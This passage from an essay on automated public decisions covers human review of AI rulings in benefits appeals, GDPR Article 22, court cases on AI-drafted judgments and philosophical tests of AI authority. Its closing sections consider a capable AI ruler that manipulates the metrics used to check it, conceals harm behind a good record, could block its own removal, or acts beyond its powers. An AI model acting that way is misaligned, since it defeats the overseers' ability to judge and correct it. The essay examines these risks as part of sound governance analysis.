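An opt-out can also harm people who don't use it. Those 2,000 appeals would occupy eight officers. If the agency can afford only eight, nobody will be left to review the system's refusals, and about 160 people whose refusals a reviewer would have overturned will lose a year's payments. Each of them has a stronger complaint than a claimant who wants a person to decide from the start, because that claimant would usually get the same result either way. An agency with few officers should therefore use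 them for reviews first and offer the opt-out with any time left over. If it can afford both without cutting services, taxpayers would have little reason to object, and someone like Jeb could have a human decision without imposing one on Maria.

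## Whether a human signature on a machine's recommendation is enough

The agency could try to avoid choosing between its officers and the AI system by having the system recommend a result and draft the letter for an officer to sign. Every claimant would then have a human decision, at least on paper. But an officer who decides appeals herself handles 250 a year, with a little over six hours for each. If the agency kept only four officers to sign all 10,000 letters, each officer would have less than 40 minutes per file. At some point a signature becomes a nominal sign-off, meaning the officer approves the result without the time, information or power to decide otherwise.

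### What counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally need the exception for decisions authorised by law. Article 22 therefore doesn't stop a legislature from giving disability appeals to a machine, as long as the law includes suitable safeguards.

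An organisation might try to avoid the article by adding a human who always agrees with the machine. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this with guidance that requires the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for someone who wanted a loan, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

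This closes an obvious loophole, but frequent agreement is an imperfect sign of careless review. If a system were right 99% of the time, even a careful officer would agree with it nearly always. To tell her apart from a careless one, a court would have to look at what she read and whether she could have refused the recommendation.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the new wording was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states have also resisted that change. An April working paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition. The June draft of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) mainly clarifies the contract exception, which a company could rely on even if a human could have made the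 same decision. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can't start until Parliament settles its own. The existing article applies until the two agree.

The UK, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already changed its version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make many such decisions if they inform the people affected, let them give their views and contest the result, and offer human intervention. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move from a prohibition to a right of challenge,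 according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The law has therefore moved from something like the selective claim towards the review claim.

The restriction remains tighter for sensitive information such as health data, which a disability agency can hardly avoid using. The agency would need either each claimant's explicit consent or a law that required or authorised automated decisions for reasons of substantial public interest.

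The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful. It requires organisations to consider how much a decision relies on profiling, and it lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases count. Under the much looser rule for the intelligence services, a decision isn't entirely automated if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if nobody takes that opportunity.

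The ICO proposes a stricter reading for everyone else in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the automated output and be able to override it. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it.

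### Judges who see a score

American courts have faced the same problem with risk scores. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. The judge mentioned his high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine the program's formula, which its maker kept secret.

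In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a score, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and reports that contain scores must carry written warnings about the scores' limits. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

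A judge can meet the requirement to give reasons other than the risk score even if those reasons didn't influence her decision. She may see "high risk", decide on six years, and then find reasons in the file to justify that sentence. The trial judge in *Loomis* said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but nobody could check. Courts could get better evidence of the score's influence by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the score.

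The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats systems that help judges interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. The Act's preamble adds that final decisions must remain "human-driven", but it is arguable whether a judge who signs machine-written drafts meets that requirement. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Commission proposed delaying those for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a May deal on a new timetable, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's approval in June.

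### The school case in Johannesburg

*FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa about two children's schooling, came close to testing whether a judge's signature is enough. The children's wealthy father had agreed in his 2019 divorce to pay for private schools. In November 2025 he asked the court to move the children to a public school. An acting judge refused and ordered that they stay where they were. In March 2026 the acting judge ruled that the order would apply while the father tried to appeal, and the father challenged that ruling before three judges.

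Shortly before the hearing in May, the father's lawyers gave the court a list of errors in the March judgment. Some real cases had the wrong references, and some quotations came partly from other judgments. The judgment also cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyers accepted the list, and both sides agreed that her barrister had not supplied the false references.

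On 31 July the court dismissed the father's appeal. Justice Wright, with Justice Mahosi agreeing, held that the acting judge's order was right because moving the children during the school year would harm them. Wright expressly declined to discuss AI. Justice Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, without deciding whether the acting judge had used it. Opperman wrote that if the true decision-maker had been a machine, this would have infringed the father's constitutional right to have a court hear his dispute. Opperman also thought the errors amounted to a prima facie case of professional misconduct, which the acting judge has yet to answer.

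The law firm Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* notes that these remarks don't bind later courts. They are still interesting because all three judges thought the order was correct, so if the father had a complaint about a machine, it wasn't that he had lost a case he should have won. Opperman responded by reconsidering the evidence under the law as it really stood, which gave the father a judge's own view of his case and the same result.

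India's Supreme Court set a stricter rule that month. It held that a decision relying on fabricated precedents does not count as a decision, whether or not they affected the result, and sent the case back for a new hearing. The rule gives judges a strong reason to check their sources. But a similar rule in Johannesburg would have reopened the question of where two children went to school, even though three judges agreed on the answer.

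Webber Wentzel's main worry is that it is hard to prove a judge's sign-off was only nominal. A court's deliberations are confidential, and South African law presumes that judges honour their oath. The errors came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations. A better AI system would have cited real cases correctly, leaving no such errors to find, so nominal sign-offs get harder to detect as these systems improve.

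The firm hopes that disclosure will help. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to declare any material contribution by generative AI, while guidance in England and Wales generally doesn't. With disclosure, the father would know that the acting judge had used a tool, but not whether the judge had been ready to disagree with it. To find that out, he would need something like a record of the draft and the judge's changes.

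### What the human can change

People who sign off on a machine's recommendations vary greatly in their power to change them. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute hearings, launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can revise before issuing, so the arbitrator has full power over the result. The parties have also chosen this arrangement, unlike most people who deal with a government office.

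Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, which Pasquale criticises, formally gives officials the same power. Google's software would analyse the transcript of a hearing and draft a ruling for a human referee to check. The state hoped to cut the time it takes to write a decision from hours to minutes. A legal-aid lawyer told the news site Gizmodo in 2024 that this would happen only if the check was cursory. That is a little too strong, since the software also saves typing time, but the referee's approval means little unless she compares the draft with the transcript. A mistake she misses may be permanent, because a court hearing a further appeal must generally accept findings of fact supported by evidence.

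Staff had much less power under the assessment tool that Australia began using for home aged care in November 2025. An assessor answered questions about an older person's needs, and an algorithm turned the answers into a level of funding. According to press reports at the time, an assessor who thought the level was too low couldn't override it, so the older person had to ask for a review. The assessor supplied data for the decision but didn't make it. Weisenberger (2026), in *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health*, reports that one in four people being assessed will never meet their assessor.

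### How often reviewers overrule machines

Officials who can overrule a machine often don't. Poland used to sort unemployed people into groups by algorithm to decide what help they could get, and clerks changed the result in only 0.58% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, in 3.2% of cases.

A low reversal rate limits how many errors reviewers can correct, though it doesn't prove that they are careless, because the machine may usually be right. If the invented agency's reviewers reversed 0.58% of results, they would change 58 a year. Even if every change was correct, 742 of the system's 800 errors would remain.

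Overruling the machine more often may not help either. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied US bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better. Judges observe things in court that aren't in the algorithm's data, and this extra information evidently led most of them to worse decisions and a few to better ones.

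Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the human was stronger, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Many of the experiments used brief tasks and systems that are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained officials. But the pattern counts against a policy of adding human reviewers because machines have become more accurate.

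Some reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, the family screening tool showed call workers wrong scores for some families because of a technical fault. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family and could often see that the score didn't match it.

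### When a second look adds errors

Suppose officers at the invented agency review all 10,000 of the system's results. They correct 200 of its 800 errors (25%) but wrongly reverse 276 of its 9,200 correct decisions (3%). The total number of errors rises from 800 to 876, and the error rate from 8% to about 8.8%. The officers add more errors than they remove, even though they leave 97% of correct decisions alone, because they see more than eleven correct decisions for every wrong one.

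Let p be the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only when

c × p > f × (1 − p)

which is the same as p > f / (c + f). With c at 25% and f at 3%, more than 10.7% of the reviewed decisions must be wrong. At 8%, the agency is below that threshold. It could get above it by training its reviewers, but they would have to catch more than 34.5% of the errors without wrongly reversing any more correct decisions.

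The threshold becomes harder to reach as the machine improves. If the system made only 200 errors a year, reviewers who wrongly reversed 3% of its correct decisions would introduce 294 new errors, more than they could remove even if they caught all 200.

The agency can get a better result from the same reviewers by choosing what they review. Suppose the system refuses 5,000 of the 10,000 appeals and all 800 of its errors are wrongful refusals. If officers review only the refusals, 16% of the decisions they see are wrong. They still correct 200 errors, but now wrongly reverse only 126 decisions, 3% of the 4,200 correct refusals. The total number of errors falls to 726. The new errors are wrongful payments, which harm claimants less than wrongful refusals do. Letting claimants request a review can work for the same reason, since people who know the system has misread their file are more likely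 to ask.

This depends on measuring c and f. Airport-security managers have long tested scanner staff by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans they watch. The agency could similarly add files with recommendations it knows are wrong to each reviewer's work, as long as it stopped the wrong letters from going out. Reviewers who caught none of these errors would be giving only nominal approval, however the agency described it in its policy.

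### What the arguments ask of a reviewer

An officer who reviews a machine's recommendations might add a few errors and still give claimants something of value, because accuracy isn't the only reason to want a reviewer. What she must do depends on the reason for having her there.

If claimants are owed reasons that somebody stands by, the officer has to know the grounds well enough to defend them, and to change the result if they don't hold up. She could rely on the system to find the relevant page of a medical report, but she would have to read that page. If she signs a letter she hasn't understood, the claimant is worse off in one respect than with an openly automated letter, because the signature falsely implies that a person has weighed the case. Opperman similarly argues that judges' decisions must reflect their own considered view.

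The argument from standing covers only decisions that condemn someone, such as the 200 appeals that depend on a claimant's honesty. To condemn a claimant, the officer must hear the claimant's answer, be free to reject the accusation, and believe it herself. It would help if she formed her own view before seeing the system's, since someone who starts with "this claimant lied" may take every hesitation as a sign of guilt.

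An officer needs different things depending on the purpose of her empathy. If the purpose is to understand the facts, she needs a chance to ask questions, and the error rate shows how well she does. If it is to give the claimant recognition, she must attend to that particular person, which she can hardly do while clearing a queue of letters. If it is to show mercy, she needs the power to depart from the usual result, which the law on disability payments may not give her.

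Letting an officer reverse any refusal for any reason creates a problem for equality, because claimants once again have an official to please, and articulate claimants may find that easier. To treat claimants equally, the officer should reverse refusals only on published grounds and record which ones she used. The larger danger in an automated agency comes from whoever controls the system's settings. An officer who reviews individual files can't restrain that person unless she can also report patterns to an independent body.

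A human signature provides accountability only if the reviewer can change the result and must answer for how she reviewed it. Someone above her must also answer for the system and for how much time she has to review its recommendations. Otherwise, her signature can make accountability worse.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what went wrong, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

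In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault for not watching the road. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and had given her the job of watching a machine that usually needed no help, which people are known to do badly.

An officer who signs 2,500 of the system's letters a year would start with about 200 wrong ones. If the agency disciplines her whenever one gets past her, it is punishing her for the workload it set. The acting judge in Johannesburg is in a different position because nobody forced him to cite the invented case without looking it up, whatever produced it. Blame is fair when the reviewer had the means to do better, so the agency should record how long the officer had and what the system showed her.

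Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the most thorough critique of human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm by making governments and the public comfortable with faulty algorithms and by shifting responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who use it. The court experiments in which even minimal human review removed the fairness gap support his fear, because they suggest that a signature can make an agency seem more legitimate without adding to its right to decide.

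Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency. An agency that couldn't say what share of errors its reviewers catch would not be allowed to use them as a safeguard.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar conclusion about Article 22. He considers the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and finds that it has failed on all of them. He wants the law to involve humans before, after and above the loop as well as in it. At the benefits agency, that could mean consulting disabled people before the design is final, hearing challenges to decisions afterwards, and giving a body the power to suspend the system.

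Article 22 has given people a way to challenge automated systems, so "failed on all counts" seems too harsh a verdict on what it has done for them. The SCHUFA ruling brought credit scores within its scope. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court sided with drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, because the company's human review appeared to be little more than symbolic. In neither case did the right guarantee people a thoughtful human at the start.

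### The best case for review

The strongest defence of reviewers is that they can have information the machine lacked. The Allegheny workers knew things about a family that made a faulty score look odd. A claimant who asks for a review may bring a letter proving that the March medical report belongs to somebody else. The officer who reads it can correct the result without being better than the system at assessing claims. If she only rereads the same file, she mostly adds her own mistakes to the system's.

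The agency should give the letter to the system and run the case again, which will settle many reviews with little effort. But if the claimant is complaining about how the system reads such letters, a second run could repeat the fault. A person from outside the process can ask whether the question was wrong, for example because a form has no place to record pain that starts after 30 metres.

Green's proposal needs such people too. A public body can approve a system based on last year's tests, but somebody has to notice when this year's cases look different. The agency's six review officers could do this if they recorded why they reversed each decision and someone had to respond when the same reason kept appearing. They would then correct some refusals for claimants who asked for a review, and also find faults that affected other people.

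## Whether an AI system could hold legitimate authority

Most of the arguments so far start from what a human might add to a decision. Another approach is to ask what anyone needs to have a right to decide, and whether an AI system could have it. Suppose the legislature makes the benefits system's rulings final, so that no officer reviews a refusal and no tribunal hears an appeal. The system would have power over claimants, but they might have no duty to accept its rulings.

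### Raz's conditions

The main test in Joseph Raz's service conception doesn't mention human beings. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to someone else's. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the two main conditions in his answer:

- The normal justification thesis: people are likely to follow the reasons that already apply to them better if they accept the authority's directives as binding than if they try to follow those reasons directly.
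- The independence condition: on the matter in question, it is better to follow those reasons well than to decide for oneself.

Suppose claimants would misjudge their own entitlement 25% of the time, while the agency's officers are wrong 12% of the time and the system 8%. If claimants have good reason to take exactly what the law allows them, they will follow that reason better by accepting the system's rulings. On the normal justification thesis alone, the system qualifies as an authority over them. The officers qualify too, because the thesis requires an authority to improve on people's own judgment, not on rival authorities. If an officer would pay a claimant and the system would refuse her, something other than the thesis has to determine whose decision prevails.

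The independence condition protects choices that people should make for themselves even if they make them badly, such as whom to marry. Placani gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about toys loses nothing by deferring to the board, but the condition might not be met for a member who saw the choice as an important exercise of her autonomy. Disability appeals easily meet the condition, since nobody thinks a claimant should rule on her own case.

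It is less clear that a machine could legitimately choose the test those appeals apply. Citizens should arguably decide for themselves whether the state should support people who can walk 60 metres in pain, even if a machine would decide more wisely. This argument extends Raz's condition from individuals to a whole people. If the extension is sound, an AI system could have authority to apply the disability law but not to write it.

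### Who claims the authority

Raz also thinks an authority must be capable of claiming authority. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026), this means that it must be able to communicate its directives, and that people must be able to tell what it has directed without weighing the reasons for and against. Leiter Reports' *Authorities that Perform a "Partial Service"* (2007) quotes Raz on this last requirement. The requirement makes sense because a ruling can't settle a dispute if people have to reopen the dispute to find out what the ruling was.

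A letter from the system stating that payments will stop on 1 March meets both requirements. A risk score of 0.7 doesn't, since somebody still has to decide what to do in response. A ruling that the agency must pay "whatever is fair" doesn't meet both either.

But claiming authority may also require someone who intends to claim it. Rabanos and Spaić argue that language models produce legal texts without intentions, and that law can exist without an intention behind it. They describe a law that the 35 councillors of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in 2023. A councillor later revealed that ChatGPT had written all of it from a 49-word prompt.

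The case supports their claim about law, since the text seems just as binding even though something with no intentions wrote it. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT had authority, because residents had to obey the law only because the council passed it. The benefits system is different because no council votes on each ruling. The legislature could still claim authority on the system's behalf by passing a law that makes the system's rulings binding on claimants. That would seem to satisfy Raz's requirement easily, but it would leave open whether the authority belongs to the system or to the legislature.

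### Volokh's test

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would judge a machine only by what it produces, whatever goes on inside it. He proposes a contest between an AI program and, say, ten average human judges. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did. It needn't match the best judges, because it would mostly replace ordinary ones. For questions of fact, Volokh suggests a separate test using recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth.

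Volokh uses persuasion as the test for legal questions because experts disagree about which rulings are correct, but each can say whether an opinion convinced her. A program that writes persuasive briefs could write the best opinion it can for each possible result, then choose the most persuasive one. Volokh compares the next step to a law firm promoting an associate. The partners check her drafts one at a time until they trust her work, then make her a partner and stop checking. If judges rarely need to change a program's drafts, he sees no objection in principle to letting it decide cases.

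One objection is that a program's success at persuading a panel reflects its skill at arguing as well as its judgment. Suppose the panel accepts 95 of the program's 100 opinions. The organisers then have the program argue for the opposite result in every case, and a similar panel accepts 60 of those opinions. In at least 55 cases, the program has persuaded experts of both results. Volokh replies that retired judges have decades of practice resisting manipulation, and that it makes no sense to say a judge keeps persuading you but is bad at judging. But you could sensibly say that your agreement proves little if you would also have agreed with the opposite ruling. The organisers could largely address this problem by showing the panel the best opinion for each side and asking human lawyers to look for errors in both.

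Others object to judging machines by their output. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks a ruling needs the right basis as well as the right result. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh discusses, argue that following a rule means taking part in a way of life, which a machine can't do because it never had a childhood. Volokh replies by imagining two machines. Judge Hal applies rules its programmers gave it, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and compares them with precedent. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby.

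This is a good reply if courts exist only to produce good results, which is roughly what Volokh thinks. He treats a judge's oath and sense of personal responsibility as means to fair, sound and efficient decisions. Someone who thinks a convicted man is owed a judge with the standing to condemn him won't accept the reply, whatever the result of a contest between judicial opinions.

Volokh thinks the US Constitution assumes human judges, so even if a program passed the test, the country would normally have to amend the Constitution before the program could become a judge. An amendment requires broad support.

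### Being right and being in charge

Suppose a retired tribunal judge, Ruth, studies the agency's files at home and publishes her own ruling on every appeal. She is wrong 4% of the time, half as often as the system. Claimants might learn a lot from her, but nobody would have to obey her. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of thinking that expertise alone gives someone authority the "expert/boss fallacy" (cited in Rost 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). Daniel Viehoff, also a philosopher, reaches the same conclusion without doubting that experts know more.

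A follower of Raz can reply that Ruth fails the normal justification thesis. The agency ignores her rulings, so a claimant who treated them as binding would only confuse her own affairs. That seems right, but it means that accuracy alone isn't enough to give Ruth legitimate authority. Obeying her would do little good unless she held a recognised office, and Raz's thesis doesn't specify who may give her one. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues more generally that the thesis doesn't capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. According to Placani, Raz accepted that his two conditions aren't always sufficient.

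The democratic objection also applies to human officials. An officer's good record doesn't entitle him to decide appeals, and he would have to stop if the agency dismissed him. So the objection rules out machines that take power because they are accurate, but not machines that the public has appointed.

### Voting for a machine

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a republic founded in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model called Judge.AI applies them. The model can also advise people on the law before they act. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome such a judge if it reads statutes better than humans do.

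If the republic's citizens approve Judge.AI in a fair vote, they can give the same good answer about who put it in charge as they would for a human judge. They also keep the power to change the laws it applies. They would lose that power if they elected a permanent AI legislature, because later citizens would have no say in how it governed them. A vote has authority partly because it gives people an equal say, so it is a poor justification for permanently ending that say.

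Voters also need to know what they are appointing. A language model's values come from its training, and the company that trained it chose many of them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses the AI company Anthropic's method of training its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The essay proposes that the public make such constitutions, as part of a scheme that includes special AI courts. This would give citizens some control over how Judge.AI fills gaps in the law, which they wouldn't get by voting to buy a finished product.

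Approving an AI judge is also different from approving the industry that builds it. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) asks on what basis AI companies consider themselves democratically authorised to develop such disruptive technology. The citizens of Kieffaber's republic could vote on which model to appoint after companies elsewhere had decided which models would exist. They would have less control than the vote suggests, though citizens who elect a human judge don't choose the law school that trained her either.

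### If AI systems were persons

Future AI systems might be moral agents, able to respond to moral reasons and take responsibility for what they do. They might also be persons with moral claims of their own. An AI system can have power without being either. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some systems already act as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, and says that this implies nothing about consciousness or personhood. But several objections to giving machines a *right* to power assume that machines aren't moral agents.

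Rawls thought citizens have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act from principles of justice. *Artificial Persons* (2026) considers whether AI systems could have these powers. Tests could plausibly show whether a system understands and applies a principle. Acting *from* a principle also requires the right kind of motive, and it isn't clear that a being without consciousness can have motives in this sense. The difference matters because Rawls wanted to distinguish citizens who are committed to justice from those who comply only when it suits them. A judge of the second kind could pass every test and still become dangerous when unobserved.

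If an AI judge had a genuine sense of justice, some objections would weaken or disappear. It could stand by its reasons, and it might have standing to blame an offender. If the community accepted it as a citizen, it could be tried itself, and a penalty might matter to it. It might also meet the conditions for authority set by Stephen Darwall, a critic of Raz. *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, by Star and Delmas, discusses Darwall's view that authority is a relationship between parties who can make claims on each other and hold each other to account.

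Even if an AI system were a person, the democratic objection would remain, because being a person doesn't entitle anyone to rule other people. The publicity requirement would also remain, as would the danger that one system's mistakes will affect thousands of people at once. Worries about equality would get worse, because the argument that a claimant can't be a machine's inferior, which Kolodny's account now allows, would be much harder to make.

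Personhood would also limit how humans could control the system. The agency can now rewrite its software whenever tests reveal a fault. But rewriting a person's values without consent would be a serious wrong, and a judge who feared being rewritten could hardly rule freely against the agency. Humans therefore might not rightly be able to keep close control over an AI system that was enough of a person to hold authority in its own name.

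### A ruler nobody can check

So far the machine has been only somewhat better than the officers. Rost asks what happens when a ruler is far more capable than the people it governs. He distinguishes opaque reasoning from incomprehensible reasoning. Opaque reasoning is hidden, perhaps because researchers lack the tools to inspect it, and better tools may reveal it. People couldn't follow incomprehensible reasoning even with full access to it.

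Raz's view seems to offer a way round this, since people can rely on an authority without following its reasoning. But Raz also requires that they be able to know it meets his conditions. Otherwise, he says, their belief in its authority is "haphazard". The agency could check the benefits system by investigating 500 rulings a year in full and seeing whether the error rate was still about 8%. But if an AI system had managed a country's economy for 20 years, nobody could rerun those years under a human government for comparison. The system could also anticipate and influence the statistics people use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether they still measured what mattered.

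Rost thinks that several safeguards would fail together if a ruler were vastly more capable than its overseers. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint another. These checks can make up for one another because legislators and their advisers understand enough economics to use them. Overseers of a vastly more capable ruler would lack the understanding that every check requires.

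Rost's tests come largely from democratic and republican theory, so a machine that people can't understand may have been bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission, get mixed results on the same tests. This doesn't fully answer someone who thinks legitimacy requires only good outcomes. But that person still needs a way to find out whether the outcomes are good, which is also difficult when people can't understand the machine.

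Placani doubts that people can satisfy Raz's requirement even with human authorities. She argues that someone who finds that an authority improves her conduct has a reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not a reason to believe that it is. Raz's followers can answer that improving people's conduct is most of what makes an authority legitimate, so evidence that it does this is also evidence of its legitimacy. Placani also argues that if people wrongly believe that a ruler serves them well, their belief may explain and even excuse their obedience, but it doesn't justify it. This point is more worrying than her first when the authority is an AI system, because a sufficiently capable one could produce that belief whether or not it was true.

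Two AI rulers could have identical public records even though one serves its people well and the other hides the harm it does. If Brinkmann is right that legitimacy can be impossible to detect, the first may be legitimate although nobody can tell. On Raz's view it isn't legitimate, because nobody can know that it meets his conditions. This disagreement makes little practical difference to the citizens, who can't tell which ruler they have and would obey the right one only by luck.

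Greater ability doesn't always make a decision harder to check. A system might read 4,000 pages of medical records and find the one scan that proves a claim, and an officer could confirm it in a minute. Rost thinks a superintelligent ruler would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways that people can follow. That may be true of managing an economy, but not where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. Rost also suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the results. Disability appeals fit that limit much better than economic policy does, because they have a legal test and medical evidence.

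### Authority on loan

In a democracy, public officials hold nearly all their authority on behalf of others who can take it back. Humans' ability to take back an AI system's power therefore does not by itself show that the authority was never its own. A benefits agency can dismiss its officers, and a legislature can usually abolish their jobs, but an officer's ruling still binds a claimant while he holds the post. If she refuses to repay an overpayment, she fails in a duty to the public, not to him personally.

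Whether humans can reverse the system's rulings matters more. If a minister can change any ruling she dislikes before it takes effect, the system is only advising her. If the legislature can withdraw the system from future cases but its past rulings stand, the system is deciding cases much as an officer does. Unlike the officer, though, it can't accept the office, resign from it or answer for how it used its powers. So the authority seems to belong to the agency, which exercises it through the system. A system that was a moral agent could hold the office as the officer does.

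The people governed must also be able to take authority back in practice. Rost describes how the Romans could appoint a dictator in an emergency, for no more than six months. Cincinnatus, the best-known example, dealt with a military crisis in 458 BC and resigned after 16 days. But other Romans could have shamed or punished him if he had stayed. If an AI system could prevent its removal but chooses not to, the people it governs depend on its goodwill, much as Nora depends on her husband's in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*.

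People may also give up control gradually without anyone seizing it. Rost expects legislatures to hand a successful system one new task after another, each by a proper vote. In a crisis, the system might act beyond its powers, and people would probably approve afterwards if it succeeded. Engin and colleagues describe a related paradox in which, as a system performs better, people become less able to second-guess it meaningfully and face more pressure to defer to it. If the benefits system's error rate fell from 8% to 0.5%, a minister would have trouble defending the expense of keeping trained officers in reserve, even though the legislature would need them if it ever withdrew the system.

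A fixed term would help because the legislature would have to decide to keep the system rather than find the will to remove it. The law could end the system's power every five years unless the legislature renewed it, and require the agency to show before each renewal that it could hear the appeals without the system.

### The law in late 2026

In late 2026, the law in Albania, the EU and the UK held people or human institutions responsible for automated decisions but did not require a human to make every one. Albania's Constitutional Court held that using AI can't transfer public powers. If that is right, the prime minister gave his AI "minister" no authority.

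Under the UK's rules, the benefits agency could let its system decide all 10,000 appeals if the agency met the conditions for using health data. But it couldn't make the system's refusals final, because it would have to offer human intervention to claimants who challenged them.
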